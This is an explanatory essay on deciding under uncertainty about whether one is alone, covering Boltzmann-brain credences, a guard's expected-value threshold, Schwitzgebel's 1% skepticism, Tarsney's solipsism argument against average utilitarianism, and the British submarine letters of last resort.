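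The conference is an ordinary case by Adlam's distinction, because the people there are not duplicates. Each of them can ask how a person with a certain name and face came to have a white hat. Azhar and colleagues also give an example closer to the Dr. Evil case. Researchers make five clones of a sleeping man, destroy the original, and put the clones in identical rooms numbered in the order the clones were made. They also assign the numbers 1 to 5 to the clones at random. Azhar and colleagues see no relevant difference between betting on the room number and betting on the random number. If every clone bets on 5 in either case, exactly one of the five wins.

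Adlam replies that the credences recommended by betting arguments depend on what the bettor wants. Suppose there are 99 duplicates of Dr. Evil. If all 100 people bet that they are duplicates, 99 win, but if they all bet that they are the original, only the original wins. Someone who wants as many winners as possible should prefer the first policy, and someone who cares only about the original should prefer the second. Counting the winners doesn't determine which policy a rational person must follow.

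If Adlam is right, you could accept that you live in a Boltzmann universe without having to conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Both the traditional argument and Pittard's would then lose a premise. But her view wouldn't give you a reason to think you are ordinary. If you lived in a Boltzmann universe and felt sure you were an isolated brain, you would break no rule about dividing credence between duplicates, though you would lose your scientific evidence that you live in such a universe.

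## How should an agent act when it cannot tell whether it is alone?

A guard who starts at even odds that somebody else is in a building, searches it carefully and finds nobody can be about 95% sure that he is alone. If he has missed somebody and switches off the lights, that person only has to find a light switch. If he bolts every door for a long weekend, that person would be trapped for three days.

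### How sure is sure enough?

Let *G* be what the guard gains by acting as though he is alone if nobody is there, and *L* what the same action costs if somebody is. Both are measured against doing nothing. If his credence that he is alone is *p*, his expected gain from acting is

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

If switching off the lights would do as much good in an empty building as harm in an occupied one, the threshold is one half, and the guard's credence of 0.95 is high enough for him to go ahead. Now suppose he is deciding whether to bolt the doors, and trapping somebody would be 99 times as bad as securing an empty building would be good. Then *L* is 99, *G* is 1, and the threshold is 0.99, which his credence doesn't reach. If he bolted the doors anyway, his expected result would be 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99, or −4.

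The guard can therefore believe that the building is empty and still be right to act as if it weren't. He should put his caution in *L* rather than lower his credence, because a lowered credence would be the wrong figure to use when he decides about the lights.

An agent can also be right to act on a possibility it considers no more than 50% likely, as Dr. Evil was when he surrendered. The same goes for the lonely woman who can't tell whether her neighbours are mindless illusions. If she ignored their feelings, she would gain a little if they were illusions but do great harm if they were real people. If she thinks the harm would be 1,000 times the gain, she should treat them as people unless she is more than 99.9% sure that they aren't.

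### One more patrol, or one open door

Before he bolts the doors, the guard could search again. Suppose a second patrol has the same error rates as the first, a 0.99 chance of finding nobody in an empty building and a 0.05 chance of missing somebody who is there, and that its errors are independent. He will probably find nobody again, which would raise his credence to about 0.997, and then he can bolt the doors. If he does find someone, he holds back. His expected gain from this plan is

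0.95 × 0.99 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 99 ≈ 0.69

Without the second patrol, his best option is to hold back, which gains him nothing. The patrol is therefore worth making if it reduces his gain by less than 0.69, which is more than two-thirds of the gain from securing an empty building.

A check that couldn't change his decision is useless to him, however easy it is. If he had started at even odds and watched only the lobby monitor, whose picture has a 1% chance of being frozen, his credence would peak just below 0.99 after the third look, short of the threshold. Listening at the lobby door after those three looks would raise his credence to about 0.997.

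Alternatively, he could make the mistake less harmful by leaving one fire door that opens from the inside, so that anybody he missed can walk out. Suppose this reduces *L* from 99 to 9. The threshold then falls to 0.9, so he can act at once on his credence of 0.95, with an expected gain of 0.5. He might also find the fire door open on Monday and learn that he had missed somebody.

A second patrol would still help, but it would now be worth only about 0.42 because there is less harm to prevent. An agent should be willing to spend much more time checking whether it is alone when it can't undo its actions than when it can easily undo them.

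### Schwitzgebel's one per cent

A guard who patrols a building to check whether he is alone cannot rule out that he is dreaming the whole building. In *1% Skepticism* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel defends a credence of about 1% that some radically sceptical scenario is true, meaning one in which a large part of what he ordinarily takes for granted is false. He thinks that doubts of this kind should sometimes affect what people do.

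Some of this credence goes to dreams. Schwitzgebel thinks dreams are sketchier than waking life, but he gives a 20% chance that he is wrong. If he is wrong, he gives a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary scenes, such as sitting in his office, which makes 4% overall. Even then, most of his office experiences would probably happen while he was awake, so he multiplies by 5%. He then halves the result twice, once for doubts about how to assign credences in such cases and once "just to be skeptical about skepticism". This comes to 0.05%, which he treats as roughly 0.1%.

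He gives about another 0.1% to living in a small or short-lived simulation. A large, stable one wouldn't count, since cups and other people could still exist in it. He gives a further 0.1% to the cosmological possibility that he is a Boltzmann brain or the brief creation of an indifferent god, and reserves a little for scenarios he has overlooked. But he sees no reason to give even one in a million to aliens having put his brain in a vat last night, because he has no evidence for it. His total is between 0.1% and 1%, though he says even this could be off by a factor of ten.

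Not all of these scenarios would mean he is alone. Even if one of them is true, he thinks there is a 10% to 50% chance that his family and his readers exist, so his credence that they don't exist is between about 0.05% and 0.9%.

Such small probabilities can matter because the credence needed to act depends on the stakes. Schwitzgebel would bet a lot of money that he is awake, but he wouldn't stake his retirement fund on it to win a dollar. If the fund held a million dollars, he would need a credence above 0.999999 to take that bet, and he doesn't think his evidence supports one that high.

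### Trying to fly

Schwitzgebel was once crossing an empty campus after reading about dreams when he spread his arms and jumped, in case he could fly. In retrospect, he roughly estimates his credence that he was dreaming at 0.3%, and his chance of flying, if he was, at one half.

| | Dreaming (0.3%) | Awake (99.7%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jump** | +100 if he flies, −1.05 if he doesn't | −0.1 | about +0.05 |
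| **Keep walking** | −1 | 0 | −0.003 |

The jump was also an easy test for dreaming. In a blog post, *Credence-First Skepticism* (2022), Schwitzgebel says that when such attempts fail, he might reduce his credence that he is dreaming. On the numbers above, staying on the ground should have cut that credence from 0.3% to about 0.15%.

On another occasion he couldn't decide whether to weed the garden or read Borges. Weeding had a short-term value of −1 and a long-term value of 4, while reading had 2 and 1, so both came to 3. Then he remembered that he might be dreaming or in a world that would soon end. With a 1% chance of a sceptical scenario, and a 50% chance in that case that the long-term benefit never arrives, reading was worth 2.995 and weeding 2.980, so he read the book. He is still almost sure that he will need his savings, so he doesn't conclude that he should spend them on a wild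 night in Las Vegas.

Sometimes the doubt makes no difference. A man whose plane was descending through fog put the chance of a fatal crash at about one in a million and the chance that he was in a short-lived simulation at about one in a thousand. He could do nothing about either, and he felt neither alarmed nor comforted.

Schwitzgebel thinks it may also be disrespectful to tell people that you are sure of your own existence but not of theirs. When he once told his teenage son, "I'm almost certain that you exist", he could only mean it as a joke. Saying "we might all be in a simulation" doesn't have this problem, because it puts the speaker and the listener in the same position.

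### Do remote possibilities cancel out?

If Schwitzgebel should jump because he might be dreaming, perhaps he should also stay on the ground because a god might punish people forever if they try to fly. Anyone can invent such possibilities, and together they would give reasons for and against every action.

Schwitzgebel replies that there are positive reasons to take dreams seriously, since people dream every night and some experts think dreams can be just like waking life, but there is no comparable reason to believe in the god who hates flying. He adds that if he did give that god a credence of, say, one in 10³⁰, he should give about the same to a god who rewards people for trying to fly, so the two roughly cancel. Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a similar "many muggers" reply to strangers who promise an enormous reward in exchange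 for your wallet, modeled on the old objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods to bet on.

These replies deal with arbitrary gods, but the payoffs inside a dream or a simulation are still guesses. If flying is worth 50 instead of 100, the expected value of jumping falls to about −0.03, and Schwitzgebel should keep walking. The choice between Borges and the weeds depends less on these guesses, because it requires only that long-term plans are less likely to pay off if the world isn't what it seems. But even there the doubt changes the totals by at most 0.02 out of 3. In these examples, a 1% doubt can break a tie or justify an experiment that has almost no downside.

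### When one in a billion outweighs everyone else

Under average utilitarianism, a far smaller doubt can dominate almost every choice. This theory values a world by the average lifetime welfare of everybody who ever lives in it, whereas its main rival, total utilitarianism, adds their welfare up. Averaging appeals to some philosophers because it avoids what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

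Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, points out that one person can hardly change average welfare in a crowded world, but could change it a great deal in a world with only one mind. Suppose you think there is a one in a billion chance that yours is the only mind, and that if it isn't, there are 100 billion other people. You can either take one unit of welfare for yourself or give 100 units to others.

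| | Effect on the average if others exist | Effect if only you exist | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One unit for you** | 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| **100 units for others** | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The two options have almost the same expected value. An average utilitarian with these credences should therefore prefer one unit for herself to anything up to about 100 units for other people, even though she is almost certain that the other people are real.

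Christian Tarsney's own example is more extreme because he counts animals. He conservatively estimates that at least 10¹⁸ creatures with welfare have lived on Earth. Ava, an average utilitarian, can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units each to 1,000 others. Giving raises the average by 10⁻¹² if the others exist, and keeping the unit raises it by 1 if they don't. In terms of the action threshold, *G* is 1 and *L* is about 10⁻¹². Ava should therefore keep the unit if her credence that hers is the only mind exceeds about one in a trillion. At a credence of one in a billion, keeping it has 1,000 times the expected value of giving.

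Tarsney thinks it would be unreasonable to give solipsism a probability below one in a billion. He argues that nobody should be more than 90% confident that their ordinary picture of the world is basically right. Most of the remaining 10% should go to possibilities nobody has thought of, but at least a tenth of it, or 1% in all, should go to known alternatives, including solipsism. Tarsney knows of no alternative that is vastly more probable than solipsism, and doubts that thousands or millions are about as plausible, so solipsism's share can't be many orders of magnitude below 1%.

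This estimate is rough, but the argument doesn't need a precise one. With 10¹⁸ creatures, Ava's own welfare gets special weight unless her credence in solipsism is well below one in 10¹⁸. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a metaphysical claim.

### Three ways to respond to Ava

Tarsney leaves three conclusions open. We could take the result to show that average utilitarianism is false. We could keep the theory but give it its own rules for choosing under uncertainty. Or we could accept the result as a surprising argument for egoism, on which the best way to improve the world is to look after yourself.

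The second option is difficult because ignoring very small probabilities isn't enough. Average utilitarianism also gives too much weight to small populations that aren't extremely improbable. Suppose Ava has a credence of 1% that only 10²⁰ creatures will ever live, and 99% that at least 10⁵⁰ will. Helping somebody by a fixed amount counts at least 10²⁸ times as much in the first case, even after allowing for its lower probability. Under average utilitarianism, she should therefore base nearly all her choices on the smaller population, even though she thinks it's unlikely.

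Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing the expected total welfare by the expected number of people. This removes the bias towards solipsism, but it can recommend an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose a fair coin decides who will live:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 1 person with welfare 10 | 9 people with 20 each | 95 ÷ 5 = 19 |
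| **Option B** | 9 people with 11 each | 1 person with 21 | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 |

Option B has the higher average on heads and on tails, yet Thomas's rule prefers option A.

Total utilitarianism avoids the problem because a unit of welfare adds one unit to the total however many people there are. The possibility that you are the only mind just makes a unit for somebody else slightly less certain to benefit anyone. If your credence that you are alone is one in a billion, you should still give up one unit for yourself to provide 1.00000001 units to others. Theories between total and average utilitarianism avoid the problem only if they are close enough to total utilitarianism. Tarsney examines one that behaves like total utilitarianism in small populations and like average utilitarianism in large ones. With plausible numbers, it still implies that an agent should count her own interests at least 10,000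 times as heavily as anybody else's.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a forum reply, tries to defend average utilitarianism with the Self-Indication Assumption, which would make solipsism about 100 billion times less likely. This would cancel the extra influence you would have if you were alone, so an average utilitarian could again be generous to others.

Commenters on that post found several difficulties. If the Self-Indication Assumption also makes her certain that infinitely many people exist, nothing she does can change the average. The bias also returns if she gives some credence to a rival rule. If she is 10% confident in a rule that leaves her credence in solipsism at one in a billion, one unit for herself still outweighs about 10 for others. Tarsney's estimate is for the claim that only *you* exist, not that some mind or other is the only one. The assumption doesn't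 lower the prior for the first claim, so it probably doesn't solve the problem.

### A submarine that hears nothing

The commander of a British missile submarine has a crew for company, but might one day have to judge from silence whether anybody at home is left to give orders. Britain always keeps one of its four missile submarines hidden at sea. According to UK Defence Journal's *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister*, ministers told Parliament that only the prime minister controls the use of Britain's nuclear weapons. A large enough attack could kill the prime minister and any deputies, and destroy the means of sending orders.

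Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of each submarine, to be opened only in that event. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) lists four possible instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, find a friendly government and serve under it, or use your own judgement. This list comes from journalists and historians. The Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that it held no documents about the options (tompashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). Nobody keeps the old letters once a new prime minister has replaced them.

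The best public account of the procedure comes from Rear Admiral John Gower, a former senior nuclear official at the ministry. Using only public information, Gower (2019) says in *United Kingdom* that a commander who suspects such an attack must first complete a "most complex and exhaustive process" with many steps, which takes considerable time. He also explains that the commander can't call home. A submarine's safety depends on nobody knowing where it is, so on patrol it listens but doesn't transmit.

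A Cabinet Office brief from June 1983, now public, describes an older rule. The commander of a Polaris submarine, the type then in service, was to open a letter from the head of the fleet if there had plainly been a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval signals from Britain had stopped for four hours. That letter set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's letter.

Four hours of silence is enough evidence for opening the first envelope, since reading a letter that sets further conditions does no harm if Britain is intact. It is often not enough for firing a missile. Suppose that faults would silence every British naval signal for that long with a probability of one in 10,000, and that the country's destruction would certainly do so. In a quiet week, the probability that Britain had been destroyed might be one in a million before the silence, and the silence would raise it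 to only about 1%. In a severe crisis, it might start at one in ten and rise to 99.9%.

The silence might also come from a fault in the submarine's receiver, which would affect every British channel at once. The crew could test for this by tuning to a foreign station, as the guard tested his monitor by sending a colleague to wave at the camera.

### Listening for the *Today* programme

The best-known check is whether the submarine can still pick up BBC Radio 4. In *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie*, Bevins (1996) reported that the historian Peter Hennessy had described this check in the preface to a book. Hennessy wrote that the commander's final check would be to tune in to *Today*, the station's morning news programme, and that the commander would open the letter if the programme was missing for "a highly secret number of days".

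Many later accounts repeat the story, but not all of them add evidence. Business Insider, for example, says the silence must last three days, but its source is again Hennessy. Ten articles that all rely on one historian count as one source, as do ten readings from the same monitor.

Hennessy had a very high level of access for his BBC documentary about the submarines, and was on board one for a launch drill, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008). So his account probably describes a real procedure, used at some time as one check among several. But no published official document confirms it, and nobody outside the system can say whether it is still in use.

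A related story is harder to believe as it stands. Forces News says that submarines reportedly went on nuclear alert briefly in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. A rule that requires days of silence wouldn't have triggered an alert that quickly. If there was an alert, it must have either come from some other rule or meant only that somebody on board started paying closer attention.

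A radio check can also fail in the opposite direction. Commenters at Naval Gazing imagine an enemy that destroys Britain and then broadcasts a fake Radio 4 so that the submarine keeps waiting. The commander's mistake would be a false alarm, in the sense of detecting a Britain that no longer exists.

### Deciding before the silence

How long a commander should wait for orders depends on what could be lost by waiting. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) quotes government papers that treat bombers and submarines differently for this reason. If nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and nobody could reach the political leadership, the head of the bomber force could order retaliation on his own authority. Bombers on the ground were easy targets, so he had to get them into the air, where they would soon run out of fuel. The head of the fleet had no such power, because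 the submarines were safe and could wait for orders.

The earlier V-bombers could also take off, wait short of a "go line", and turn back if no further order came. Taking off protected them without committing anybody to an attack. A submarine doesn't need to make such a move, but it can't recall a missile after launch.

Fixing the rules in advance means that the commander doesn't have to invent a standard of proof during the crisis. A commander who fears that everyone at home is dead may reason badly without noticing it. Under this arrangement, the commander judges whether the state still exists, and the prime minister has already decided what to do if it doesn't, unless the letter leaves that decision to the commander.

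For Gower, the letter's main purpose is deterrence. Even an enemy that destroyed everybody who could order retaliation couldn't rule out that the prime minister had already ordered it in the letter. That uncertainty deters an attack whatever the letter says, as long as nobody else knows its contents, so prime ministers don't have to commit themselves to killing millions of people after deterrence has failed. Different prime ministers may well have made different choices. Naval Gazing reports that James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, hinted that he would have ordered retaliation. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, told Hennessy that he would not have.

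The arrangement also requires trust in the crew. Britain's missiles have no electronic locks that need a code from home, since such locks would make them useless in the situation the letters are for. To prevent a mistaken or unauthorised launch, Britain instead requires several officers to act together.

Rules set in advance can go out of date. A submarine that left port shortly before Tony Blair took office in 1997 carried a letter from John Major, whom he had just defeated, and Naval Gazing says that Blair was rather irritated. The evidence a rule relies on can also stop being informative. Naval Gazing describes the Radio 4 check as listening for the station's long-wave broadcast, and WorldDAB's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026) gives old equipment and very few remaining listeners as the BBC's reasons for ending it. If a commander still used that check after 27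 June, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because the frequency would be quiet whether or not Britain existed.
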